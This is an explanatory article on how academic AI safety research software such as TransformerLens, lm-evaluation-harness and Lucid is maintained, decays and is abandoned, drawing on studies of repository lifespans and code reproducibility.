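# Maintenance and Abandonment of Academic AI Safety Research Software

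## What maintaining research software involves

Academic AI safety research software is the code that researchers write to study AI models and test them for unreliable or dangerous behaviour. One example is TransformerLens, a Python library that lets researchers record, edit or replace any internal activation (a number that a neural network computes on the way to its output) while a language model runs. Another is lm-evaluation-harness, built by the non-profit group EleutherAI to run many tests on many language models in a uniform way. A few people usually write such a tool for their own papers, and other researchers, its downstream users, then build experiments with it. The maintainer is whoever has the right and the practical responsibility to review changes, fix faults and publish new versions, and a great deal of published work can depend on one such person.

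### Repositories, releases and version numbers

Most research code is kept in a repository on a hosting platform such as GitHub. A repository holds all of a project's files and the revision history of each, stored as snapshots called commits (GitHub, *About Git*). Users report faults and ask for features by opening an issue, a public message on the project's page. Anyone who wants to change the code sends a pull request, which a maintainer reads, tests and then accepts or declines. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, version 0.4.12 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026), lists 26 first-time contributors, and somebody had to read what each of them sent. A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's control. People make forks to prepare a pull request or to continue a project after its maintainers have stopped.

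TransformerLens needs PyTorch, which does the arithmetic of running neural networks, and Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that contains the code of many openly available language models. Software that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. PyTorch and Transformers have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all.

Maintainers periodically publish a release, which GitHub's *Repositories documentation* describes as a package of the software with notes and files to download. Its version number is meant to show whether it contains breaking changes, which make code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. Under the convention in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version has the form X.Y.Z. Developers raise Z for a bug fix, Y for an addition that leaves old code working, and X for a change that may break old code. The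 developers of TransformerLens adopted this convention with version 2.0 and announced that they would remove two outdated features in 3.0. Larson (2026) removed both in *TransformerLens 3.0*.

A breaking change can alter results without producing an error message. The older loading function in TransformerLens adjusts a model's weights in three ways by default, and the new one in 3.0 does not. The older function still works, but a researcher who moves an analysis to the new function without turning on its compatibility mode may get different internal values from the same model.

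The version number of lm-evaluation-harness still begins with zero, which by convention means that anything may change at any time, as bana's *Versioning*, the documentation of an unrelated project, summarises the rule. In version 0.4.10 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, a change to only the third part of the version number, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues stopped the plain install command from installing PyTorch and the other packages that run a model. A setup script that installed only the harness then produced an installation that could not run a Hugging Face model.

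An inactive project has had no code changes within a stated period, though its software may still work perfectly well. The owner of an archived project has set its repository to read-only. An abandoned project is one that nobody intends to maintain any more. Signs of abandonment include an author's statement, archiving and long silence, of which silence is the weakest. The maintainers of a project in maintenance mode have said that they may fix serious faults but plan no new features.

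### Four kinds of work

According to *Software Sustainability & High Energy Physics* (2020), keeping research software fit for its purpose includes responding to faults, porting the code to new versions of whatever it depends on, and adding capabilities that users need. Software engineers usually also count preventive work, which removes the causes of future faults.

Fixing faults in an evaluation harness matters more than the small size of the fixes suggests. Before version 0.4.12, the harness cleaned the answer options in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with a text pattern that also deleted bracketed expressions, so some options reached the model damaged. Two contributors submitted fixes. The same release also fixed RACE, a reading test in which the harness had dropped the body of the question, and a median function that had returned an arbitrary element of the list. Faults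 like these may not stop a run, so the harness can print a score as usual, and a reader of the resulting paper cannot tell that it is wrong.

Maintainers often have to adapt their software because other people have changed a library it depends on. Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which downloads test data, let datasets include their own loading scripts, with the user's permission, until version 4.0.0 removed this feature. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user asked why an ordinary call for a well-known language dataset now produced an error, and was directed to a converted copy of the data. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) responded to the change in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* version 0.4.9.1 by pinning the library, which makes the installer accept only versions below 4.0.0. They marked the pin as temporary. Such a pin postpones the work, but the tests that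 rely on loading scripts still need new data files.

In a field that studies new models, adding functions is part of maintenance, because a tool that isn't extended to support those models loses its usefulness even if it still runs perfectly. TransformerLens covered roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and Larson reports that support lagged behind the field while requests for particular models piled up. Version 3.0 covers 48 architectures.

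That jump resulted from preventive work. Earlier versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every model architecture, and any difference from Hugging Face's original was, in Larson's words, "a latent source of bugs". Version 3.0 wraps the original code in a thin adapter for each architecture, and a new suite of checks compares each adapter's output with the original model's. The redesign took more than a year. It also changed how the library treats weights by default, which created adaptive work for downstream users.

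### Why unchanged code stops working

An old paper's code may fail to run on a new machine even when every character of it is intact. Programmers call this software rot. Konrad Hinsen, a computational scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks the phrase wrongly blames the code. In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), he proposed the term "software collapse" instead, because the code stays the same while the foundations under it move, as when an earthquake brings down a house. His *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019) lists the layers that change, from the hardware and operating system to programming languages and libraries.

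Hinsen divides scientific software into layers. The top layer is project code, the scripts and notebooks of a single study, which hardly anyone outside that study runs. Below it are domain tools, which implement the methods of one research community. Hinsen (2018), in *Digital Scientific Notations as a Human-Computer Interface in Computer-Aided Research*, puts the size of such a community at between one and a hundred research groups. Below the domain tools is infrastructure, which he splits into numerical libraries such as NumPy, used in many sciences, and, beneath them, the compilers and operating systems that scientists share with everybody else. A change in any layer can break the layers above it.

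In these terms, the notebook behind an interpretability paper is project code, TransformerLens and lm-evaluation-harness are domain tools, and PyTorch and Transformers are infrastructure. The fit is imperfect because Hinsen describes scientific infrastructure as doing the same job for its users for decades, and he locates the commercial pressure for constant change at the very bottom, in software such as operating systems. AI safety tools depend directly on libraries that the AI industry also uses, so they are exposed to the commercial pace of change much higher up. Transformers 5.0.0, for example, came 1,200 commits after the previous minor version and made incompatible changes to how the library loads weights and splits text into tokens (*pypi transformers 5.0.0*).

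Hinsen sees four possible responses to changes in the software that research code depends on. Developers can accept that their code is short-lived, repair it after each change, make it robust to changes, or build on stable foundations. He knows of no proven technique for making software robust to such changes, and most developers choose to repair or start again. If the developers of domain tools repair continuously and make breaking changes along the way, the project code that uses those tools will be short-lived, because almost nobody maintains the code of a finished study. When a domain library is small enough, Hinsen (2023) suggests in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* that users copy the parts they need into their own project and adapt them. This partial fork protects them from later changes in the library, but it makes mature foundations even more important, since each user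 now maintains a private copy.

Hinsen argues from experience and does not measure how often collapse happens. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) provide some statistical support. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think!*, they found that projects with more dependencies tend to have shorter active lives, although an inactive project may still run. Hinsen's account also leaves out some maintenance, such as fixing the GPQA fault, which came from the harness's own code and not from a change in the software it depends on.

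### A small calculation

The number of dependencies matters a great deal, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has *n* dependencies, and each has a chance *p* per year of a breaking change that affects the program. One dependency gets through a year without such a change with probability 1 − *p*. If the dependencies are independent of each other, all of them get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and after *t* years the chance that the code still works is

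(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

The model applies to unpinned code, whose users install whatever versions of its dependencies are current. Such code is common in science. In the forum thread *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, Hinsen writes that scientists typically list dependencies with no version or with a minimum such as "2.3 or higher", and a minimum lets in every later breaking change. The values of *n* and *p* below are illustrative, not measured.

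| Dependencies (*n*) | Yearly chance of a break (*p*) | Still works after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% | 16% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 21% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The damage depends only on the number of dependencies multiplied by the time without maintenance, so thirty dependencies do as much damage in one year as ten do in three. Cutting the list from thirty to ten therefore triples the time the code can go without maintenance.

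Dependencies do not break independently, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate a program's chance of survival. Many packages rely on the same few libraries and break together. If ten dependencies each have a 5% chance of breaking in a year, and all ten break exactly when Transformers does, the program has a 95% chance of surviving the year, while the formula gives 60%. The formula can also overestimate survival, because two packages that work well separately may require incompatible versions of a third, and no individual *p* includes that failure.

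The chance of a break also varies from package to package and from year to year. If nine dependencies never break and the tenth has a 50% chance of breaking, the average is 5%, but the program's chance of surviving the year is 50%, not the 60% calculated from the average. Using the average therefore makes the code look safer than it is. Version 5 of Transformers was the library's first major release in five years, so code written in the months just before it had much less time until a major release than code written at the start of that period. The table gives reason to expect trouble within a few years, but it can't be used to predict when a particular program will fail.

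### Credit, contracts and careers

Universities mostly reward work other than software maintenance. In *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019) observe that hiring and promotion depend heavily on well-cited papers, and that researchers who mainly develop software often have fewer of them. They also describe the missing tests and thin documentation in research code as a natural result of how scientists are judged. Some journals publish software, but computer scientists rarely use them.

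A doctoral student who writes an interpretability library for a paper collects citations whether or not the library still installs two years later. Answering strangers' bug reports helps them but delays the student's next paper. When the student graduates and the grant ends, other people still use the library. *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) describes much research software as the side effort of "itinerant laborers" (graduate students and postdocs) and adds that even long-serving developers eventually retire or move on. The computer scientist Reiner Haehnle considers this arrangement generally unsustainable beyond a project or a PhD.

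Funding does little to correct this. Hinsen wrote in 2017 that institutions and funders recognised the importance of scientific infrastructure but not yet that of domain tools, which include most AI safety libraries. Malviya Thakur and colleagues also list funders' low regard for software work among the problems particular to scientific projects. Volunteers fill part of the gap, but they can leave at any time, and some leave exhausted.

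Research software engineering developed in response to these demands. The name came into use in the United Kingdom around 2012 for professionals whose main job is building and maintaining software for research. Hasselbring and colleagues describe them as combining an intimate understanding of research with expertise in software engineering. In 2019 they still called the role relatively new in academia, though growing quickly in many countries. Several British universities have set up central pools of these engineers, often on permanent contracts. Permanent staff can maintain software after a grant or PhD ends, but only the software their pool agrees to look after.

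## How quickly research code falls inactive or stops running

A repository can disappear, its developers can stop changing it, or its code can stop running. Researchers have to measure these outcomes separately, because an inactive project may still work, and a downloadable one may never have worked outside its authors' laboratory. Published lifespans usually come from commit dates, which a program can collect for thousands of projects. Checking whether code runs can take a person several hours per project, so studies that do this use much smaller samples.

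### Whether the repository still exists

Code on GitHub rarely disappears within a few years. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) identified 309 repositories that software engineering researchers had published with their own papers. All but three or four were still online in 2021 (the paper gives both numbers). Most were fairly young, since researchers in that field hardly mentioned GitHub before 2014.

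Links to other kinds of host have done worse. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, checked the links to code and data in ten years of papers from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Only 36% of the links in papers from 2015 still worked, compared with 94% of those from 2024. The share jumps from 37% for 2016 papers to 77% for 2017 papers, which is too abrupt for steady decay with age to be the only explanation. A change in where authors put their files could explain the jump, because some ICSE authors used project or university websites. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a study of papers on language technology from 2020 to 2023, gives some support to that idea. Most links to code still worked, whereas most of the tools were on personal or institutional websites and some were no longer maintained.

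For machine learning, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined the accepted papers of five large conferences from 2021 to 2025. A language model picked the link most likely to lead to each paper's code, and a program tried to copy the repository. For CVPR, a computer vision conference, the attempt failed for 23% of the links in 2021 papers and 21% of those in 2025 papers. Because the failure rate was almost the same for papers four years older, most of these failures probably have little to do with decay. The language model sometimes chose a link to somebody else's tool, and some papers may link to repositories that were never made public.

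The figures for another conference, NeurIPS, are less reliable. The number of its papers with no links fell from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, which looks like a change in the format of the papers rather than in authors' habits. Hicsonmez and colleagues also found repositories that contained only a short introductory file. Of the 737 repositories they copied for CVPR 2021, 649 contained code for training or testing a model.

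### Lifespans that have not ended yet

Hasselbring and colleagues collected more than 5,000 GitHub repositories with a connection to a research paper, and defined a repository's lifespan as the time between its first and last commits. The median depended enormously on how they had found the repositories:

| How the repository was found | Main fields | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a paper's identifier | Computational science, especially life sciences | 15 days |
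| A preprint mentions it | Computer science, mostly AI | 8 months |
| A paper in the ACM digital library mentions it | Computer science | 5 years |

Hasselbring and colleagues suspect that many computational scientists upload their code when the paper appears and then stop updating it. A third of the computational science repositories had a lifespan of less than a day. The five-year figure for the ACM group overstates how long researchers maintain their own code, because the papers in that group often mention software that their authors did not write, such as Guava, a Google library that researchers had studied.

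The eight-month figure for the mostly AI group has a different fault. Three quarters of those repositories had been active within the past year, so most of the lifespans were still growing when the researchers measured them. A project that began eight months before the count would be recorded as lasting eight months even if it was still being developed daily.

Statisticians call such an observation censored: the project has lasted at least this long, and nobody knows yet how much longer it will last. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a standard way of using censored observations without treating them as endings. It looks at each age at which at least one project went inactive and calculates the share of projects that got past that age, counting only those that were still under observation. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated probability of surviving beyond age *t*:

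S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every age up to *t* at which a project went inactive

Here *d* is the number of projects that went inactive at that age, and *n* is the number still active and under observation just before it.

In a hypothetical set of five repositories, A went inactive after one year, C after two and D after four. B is still active a year and a half after it began, and E is still active after six years.

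| Age | What happens | Under observation just before | Share that gets past | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A goes inactive | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 1.5 years | B leaves the count, still active | 4 | no change | 80% |
| 2 years | C goes inactive | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 4 years | D goes inactive | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 6 years | E leaves the count, still active | 1 | no change | 27% |

The estimated chance of surviving three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Counting B as ended at a year and a half would have given 40%, and counting it as a three-year survivor would have given 60%. For B, Kaplan-Meier uses only the fact that it got past the first year. The median survival time is the age at which the estimate first falls to 50% or below, which is four years here. The median of the three finished lifetimes alone is two years.

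The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. The curve stays flat at 27% after the fourth year, but that stretch is based on E alone. The method also assumes that B, after observation of it ended, had the same prospects as C, D and E at the same age. B is the youngest of the five, so if newer projects tend to die sooner than older ones, the estimate is too high.

### Twenty-eight robustness tools

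Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, applied this estimate to tools that researchers use to test whether a model still performs well when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. Of the groups of software that researchers have tracked over time, these tools are among the closest to AI safety tooling.

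They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparative review and drew 43 search terms from their documentation and code. For each term they took up to ten GitHub repositories, ranked by stars (users' bookmarks), and up to ten results from a code search. They inspected the resulting 334 new candidates by hand, excluded tutorials, loose collections of attack scripts and packages that only reproduce one paper, and kept 17. All 28 tools in the final sample are therefore meant for reuse, and 22 came from universities.

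The researchers classified each tool by its state on 21 January 2026. They counted a tool as active if its default branch, the main line of development, had received a commit in the previous 180 days, and otherwise as inactive, unless its owner had archived it. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a library for attacking models with altered inputs, which has more than 6,400 stars, the most in the sample.

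The count of five active tools depends on the 180-day limit. Eleven of the 28 tools received a commit in 2025, so a limit of about a year would have roughly doubled the count. A longer limit would have changed little for the rest, because 12 of the 22 inactive tools received their last commit in 2023 or earlier.

Owotogbe and colleagues estimated survival for 27 tools, excluding PromptBench, and measured each tool's lifetime from its first commit. They counted an inactive tool's lifetime as ending 180 days after its last commit and censored the five active tools. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The estimated probability of still being active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five.

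The first of those percentages is based on very few events. It equals 26/27 × 24/25, or 92.44%, which is the result if only two tools went inactive in their first year and one active tool left the count between those two events. One more early failure would have lowered the figure by almost four points, so the decimals are not meaningful.

The paper also contains a second, conflicting set of results, in which 85.7% of tools survive one year, 25.5% survive five, and the median survival is 2.89 years. It does not explain the difference. The two medians are almost exactly 180 days apart, so the second set probably counts each tool as ending at its last commit rather than 180 days later. If that is right, both sets describe the same histories, and the shorter median is the better estimate of when development stopped. Owotogbe and colleagues use the longer one in their conclusions.

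The study has other limits. Its ranking by stars favoured well-known tools. Few tools were old enough to inform the curve beyond five years, and the researchers advise caution about that part. The study left out PromptBench, the only tool whose owner had formally closed it, which makes the curve slightly too optimistic. Most importantly, the study uses only GitHub records, which can't show whether an inactive tool still works.

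### Scientific software that outlives its peers

A much larger study gives a more encouraging picture. Malviya Thakur and colleagues started with an index of 131 million public software projects, filtered it by size and activity, and used language models to identify scientific software from the projects' introductory files, which left 18,247 projects. They counted a project as abandoned after six months without a commit, nearly the same as the 180-day rule, and reported that their conclusions held with limits of up to 24 months.

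Over a window of 15 years, the average active life was 6.44 years. Mathematics projects lasted longest, at 7.91 years, and computer science projects shortest, at 5.74. Sorted by Hinsen's layers, code written for a single publication lasted 3.94 years on average, domain tools 6.52 and scientific infrastructure 7.44. These averages can't be compared directly with the robustness tools' median of 3.4 years, because a few very old projects raise an average but hardly affect a median.

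The researchers matched each scientific software project with two non-scientific ones that had similar numbers of commits and authors and a similar starting date. They estimated the hazard, the rate at which projects that are still active go inactive. The hazard was about 8% lower for scientific projects than for the others (a hazard ratio of 0.92). The difference is small, but many people had expected scientific projects to go inactive sooner.

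Within the scientific group, projects that started later had a higher hazard (a ratio of 1.86), as did projects with a core author from a university (1.08). These are separate effects in the model, so neither shows how new academic projects in particular fare. The university effect also mainly covers American universities, because the researchers identified academics by e-mail addresses ending in .edu, which few universities outside the United States use. Most European academic projects therefore fell into the comparison group.

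The effect of the starting date may come partly from the selection rule. The sample includes only projects with a commit after November 2018, so a project that began in 2008 could qualify only if somebody was still working on it ten years later, while one that began in early 2018 could qualify within a year. This rule probably also inflates the average life of 6.44 years. It matters less for the comparison with non-scientific software, because the researchers applied the same filters to both groups.

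Projects that relied more heavily on outside packages had a hazard ratio of 1.12, which bears on Hinsen's argument, but this association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### How sampling reconciles the results

The filters explain most of the gap between the two studies. Malviya Thakur and colleagues included only projects with more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. They deliberately excluded the one-off repositories that accompany papers, arguing that losing a core mathematics library would threaten science far more. Only 8,547 of the 227,820 machine learning projects in Papers with Code, a catalogue that links papers to their code, passed the filters (less than 4%).

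The robustness sample also excludes packages that only reproduce one paper, but it has no minimum number of commits. Seventeen of its 28 tools have 300 commits or fewer and would have failed the larger study's test. For the 11 that would have passed, the median gap between the first and last commit years is four years. For the other 17 it is one year, partly because several of them are new. Projects accumulate commits over time, so a filter on commits selects projects that have already lasted. But only two of those 11 tools were active in January 2026, about the same proportion as in the whole sample.

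Both results can be true because scientific projects that have attracted several authors and hundreds of commits hold up slightly better than similar projects elsewhere, but most research code never gets that far. Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, found that 44% of 1,798 AI paper repositories had fewer than ten commits, and only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days. The 20% figure probably overstates activity in older repositories, because the sample included some very new ones.

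### Whether the code still runs

The most thorough test of published code among these studies comes from software engineering, a field whose researchers ought to be good at packaging code. Muttakin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 packages from ICSE papers published between 2015 and 2024, in proportion to the number available from each year. They sampled only packages with working links and something to run. One author, a developer with more than 12 years of experience, spent about 500 hours on the packages. A second author spent another 150 hours on the 37 that the first could not run, and got one of them to run partially.

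Forty packages ran completely, 24 ran partially and 36 did not run. Only 13 of the 40 ran without modification, and 33 of them needed moderate or high effort. The output of 14 of the 40 matched the published results.

These rates apply to packages that were still available. Of the 1,372 ICSE papers in those years, 796 (58%) had a package that could be downloaded and contained something to run. If the sample is representative, about 23% of all the papers have code that an expert can run completely, and about 8% have code that also gives the published results.

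A downstream user who installs current versions of the dependencies on an ordinary new computer would probably do worse, because the researchers recreated old conditions. They built one 2015 package inside a container that imitated the 2012 version of Linux it needed. Where authors had not stated which versions of their dependencies they used, the researchers tried versions from about two years before publication.

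The researchers sorted the causes of failure into problems with the environment, the documentation and the structure of the package. Many authors had not listed dependencies, and some had given no instructions for running the code, so the researchers had to work out both from the code. The conference's review did not always catch such problems. One package from 2023 had badges certifying that it was available and reusable, yet a user reported errors when trying to run it that seemed to come from missing files or unstated assumptions about the system.

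These failures include code that probably never ran for anyone except its authors. In another case, a user suspected that the authors had changed the program on their own machines and had not uploaded the changes. Such a package is broken from the day it is published. Sixty-one of the 100 packages came from papers published between 2022 and 2024. Only 40 of the 100 ran completely, so at least 21 of those recent packages did not, even though their dependencies had had little time to change.

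There is less evidence on whether machine learning code still runs. Zhang tried to install five of the most popular AI repositories published in 2018 and reproduced the expected results of three. One of the other two failed because the data could not be downloaded from Google Drive, although the link worked again a few days later. The second, glow, had dependencies too complicated to set up in a few hours. Only 5.1% of Zhang's 1,798 repositories included a file for automatically rebuilding the software environment. Five famous repositories are not enough to estimate a success rate for the rest, but the two failures show that even well-documented code can fail to run because of a change at an outside service or complicated dependencies.

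A newer approach uses complaints from users. *ReproRepo* (2026) searched the GitHub issues of 12,686 machine learning papers with public repositories and found 7,553 reports of trouble reproducing results, attached to 1,149 papers (9%). That percentage is not the share of papers with faulty code. People report problems only in code they try to use, and a small number of heavily used repositories supplied many of the reports. A repository with no complaints may work well, or it may have had no users.

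Hicsonmez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the official code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant that at least 75% of a paper's claims held up, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. His results suggest that a clear paper and a helpful author can preserve a method after its code has failed, though his rate can't be compared directly with the 14 matches in the ICSE study because the fields and the standards of success differ.

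### What the studies leave unmeasured for AI safety

None of these studies gives separate figures for interpretability libraries, sparse autoencoder tools or evaluation harnesses. The robustness sample overlaps with AI safety, but most of its tools test image classifiers and other older kinds of model, and only three of the 28 were made for large language models. Hicsonmez and colleagues sorted papers by topic, including trustworthy, fair and robust machine learning, but they examined whether authors had released code, not whether it ran. The figure of 3.4 years is therefore at best a rough guide to how long an academic safety tool stays in development.

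The studies also took their measurements at one moment, so none of them ran the same code when it was new and again several years later. That comparison is the only direct way to separate code that decayed from code that never worked. For safety research, it would have to cover numerical results as well as errors, since an update can change results without raising an error, as the new loading function in TransformerLens can. Until someone runs such a test, there is no measured value for *p*, the yearly chance that a change in a dependency breaks a safety tool.

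## Lucid: an interpretability library left on TensorFlow 1

Lucid, a library for studying image-recognition models, went through, one after another, several of the outcomes that these studies measure separately. Its notebooks stopped running in the service its developers had written them for, work on the code stopped, and the owner archived the repository. Public records give dates for nearly every step. A programmer outside the original team also ported the library to another framework, which provides some evidence on whether Lucid failed because the software it depended on changed or because nobody was left to adapt it.

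### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Lucid's main use was feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what one unit in a neural network responds to. The program starts from random noise, feeds it to the model and measures the unit's response. It then works out how small changes to the image would alter that response, adjusts the image to raise it, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. In simplified form, each step is

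z ← z + η ∇*a*(τ(*g*(z)))

Here z is the list of numbers that describes the image, *g* turns those numbers into pixels, τ makes small random changes to the image, *a* is the unit's response, and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in z that raises the response fastest.

Without random disturbance, the search tends to find fine noise that excites a unit only while every pixel is exactly in place. Disturbing the image usually gives a better picture, though the unit responds less strongly. In an old copy of Lucid's tutorial, one unit of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, reached a response of 2,420 after 512 steps without disturbance. Small random shifts of the image reduced the response to 1,853, and a mixture of shifts, rescaling and rotation reduced it to 1,196.

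### From Google to OpenAI

Chris Olah, Ludwig Schubert and many others developed Lucid, according to the documentation of Lucent, a later port. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository's creation date as 25 January 2018. The developers kept it in the GitHub account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, but described it in the README as research code, not an official Google product. Lucid's notebooks accompanied articles in Distill, an online journal known for interactive explanations, and readers could run them in a browser through Google Colab without installing anything.

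Shan Carter, then a software engineer at Google, and colleagues at OpenAI published activation atlases, which Carter (2019) described in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They collected a model's internal activations for a million images, placed similar activations close together on a map, and drew a feature visualisation for each square of the map. The accompanying notebooks used Lucid. Olah's summary of his career, quoted in *Chris Olah*, lists Google Brain, OpenAI's Clarity interpretability team, and then Anthropic.

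In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image models (the announcement gives both numbers). Its main contributors were Schubert, Carter and Michael Petrov, who wrote in the announcement that Lucid, which OpenAI helped to maintain, had generated all the pictures. Producing such a collection can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and looking up a neuron on the site took seconds instead of minutes. Each neuron had its own link, so if a researcher claimed that a unit detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, readers could look at all three. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quoted the site's description of its main value as providing "persistent, shared artifacts".

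### What TensorFlow 2 changed

Microscope appeared about seven months after TensorFlow 2.0, but Lucid, the library behind it, still needed TensorFlow 1. In TensorFlow 1, a line that adds two numbers only puts the addition into a graph, a stored plan of the calculation. The program gets the result later, when it opens a session and runs the graph. With TensorFlow 2's eager execution, the same line adds the numbers immediately, as in ordinary Python. TensorFlow's migration guide calls the new design "a fundamentally different programming paradigm" and lists changes to variables, control flow and the comparison of tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work on.

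Lucid relied on the graph as something a program could edit before running it. Its bundled models came as saved graphs. To visualise a model of their own, users supplied the file's location, the name of its input and the size of its images, as a Stack Overflow user did in *Can Lucid visualize MobileNet V3 squeeze excite blocks*. Lucid then joined its own image generator to that input, found the chosen layer by name, and attached the calculation of the response and its gradient at that point. (The user's attempt failed on one kind of block even under TensorFlow 1.14, so support for newer models was already incomplete.)

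Eager execution leaves no such graph to edit. TensorFlow 2 includes a compatibility layer that lets developers turn most of the old behaviours back on. Lucid's maintainers could probably have used it to keep the old design running for some time, though they would have been relying on features intended for migration. TensorFlow's *Use TF1.x models in TF2 workflows* describes a shim, a thin layer of adapting code, for models whose Python code creates and collects variables in the old way. The shim does little for a library that loads finished graphs without their Python code. A full port would have meant rewriting the rendering loop, converting the bundled models, and checking that the new images matched the old ones.

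### From notice to archive

The maintainers put a notice at the top of Lucid's README: "We're not currently supporting tensorflow 2!" The notice is undated, but it describes TensorFlow 2 as Colab's default, so it dates from after Google made that switch. A one-line command below the notice told Colab to load version 1 instead. According to the README, volunteers maintained Lucid and could not give significant technical support.

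A maintainer published version 0.3.10 of Lucid on 19 March 2021. According to the release note, copied on SourceForge (2021), it was the "first release in a while" and was mainly meant to check that the system for publishing new versions worked again. The release also added CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. The maintainer seems to have expected further releases, but SourceForge still lists this one as the latest.

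By then the research was moving elsewhere. Anthropic introduced its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, as building on the Circuits articles that Distill published from March 2020 to April 2021. It also noted that Distill, whose Slack workspace Lucid's community had used, had gone on hiatus. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers built a new tool for large models, Garçon, and kept it closed. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Garçon inspired TransformerLens, an open library that, unlike Lucid, was taken over by others after its first maintainer. Olah is only one of Lucid's many contributors, so his move to Anthropic does not show when the others stopped. But he is one of the two developers whom Lucent's documentation credits by name, and the models studied at Anthropic were no longer the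 ones Lucid handled.

Google then removed the environment that Lucid needed from Colab in stages, according to Colab's *Release notes*. On 11 August 2022 it ended support for TensorFlow 1. The command in Lucid's README stopped working, as a reply in Google's developer forum confirmed in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*. The same thread suggested installing TensorFlow 1.15 by hand. On 6 December 2022 Google moved Colab to Python 3.8, which has no TensorFlow 1 packages, and kept the previous environment as a fallback only until the middle of the month. In *Installing TensorFlow 1.x on Google Colab December 2022* (2022), a user who had relied on the manual installation reported that the command now produced an error and that the oldest version available was 2.2.0.

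Lucid's repository received its last push, or upload of changes, on 6 February 2023. In November 2023 an account named CodeSmileBot opened an issue about a few lines of data-handling code, and on 10 April 2024 the owner archived the repository, according to GitHub's banner. By the method Owotogbe and colleagues used for robustness tools, which counts 180 days from the last push, Lucid's active life ended in August 2023. Its notebooks had lost their intended environment a year earlier, so a survival curve based on activity would date Lucid's end too late for anyone who used it through Colab.

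### Notebooks that no longer run

The tutorials and all the README's notebooks for Distill articles (Feature Visualization, Building Blocks, Differentiable Image Parameterizations and Activation Atlas) use Lucid, which requires TensorFlow 1. None of them can run in today's standard Colab environment without changes.

Some authors had sensibly pinned the version of Lucid. The notebook that reproduces results from the Feature Visualization article installs Lucid 0.0.5, and the old copy of the tutorial installs 0.2.3. Neither pin fixed the version of TensorFlow, so the notebooks ran on whichever version Google supplied at the time. Lucid's developers had left TensorFlow out of the list of packages that the installer fetches because it came in separate packages for machines with and without a graphics processor, and naming either could conflict with the one a user already had. They recommended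 using whatever version was installed.

Lucid also had problems besides TensorFlow. One cell in the old tutorial joins lists of rotation angles in a way that only Python 2 allows, and Google finished removing Python 2 from Colab in March 2022. Outside Colab, a user reported in January 2021 that a notebook for collecting activation atlas data did not work, and the report was still open when the owner archived the repository.

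A determined user can still run the notebooks by building an environment with Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.15 on a private machine or in a container. This lets a specialist check a published picture, but it does not provide the browser-based experimentation "with no setup" described in the README.

Microscope is less exposed to this problem because a web server can deliver its finished image files without TensorFlow. Its survival depends on OpenAI continuing to host it. OpenAI's 2020 launch announcement, which planned to add more models and techniques "in the coming months", is still online, but that doesn't show that the service still works or that anyone maintains it. If the files disappeared, regenerating them with the original code would require the same old environment that the notebooks need.

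### Lucent, Luna and the copies

Lucent, an adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch, was the most successful effort to rescue Lucid and began before the older library had failed. Lim Swee Kiat, who had no connection with the Clarity team, created the repository on 9 May 2020 and published a first version on 21 May. In the README, the developers credit Lucid's authors, take the blame for any faults in the port and describe the software as "pre-alpha". Tom Lieberum later developed Lucent further and wrote documentation for it. In it, he describes the project as under active development, although the tutorial and graphical interface are still marked as unfinished.

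Lucent's last numbered release, 0.1.8, dates from 1 May 2021, according to the Python package site piwheels. Researchers were still using the library three years later. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which questions the reliability of feature visualisation, used version 0.1.8 to produce its visualisations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which studies the same network as Lucid's tutorial, used Lucent's copy of the model with only small changes.

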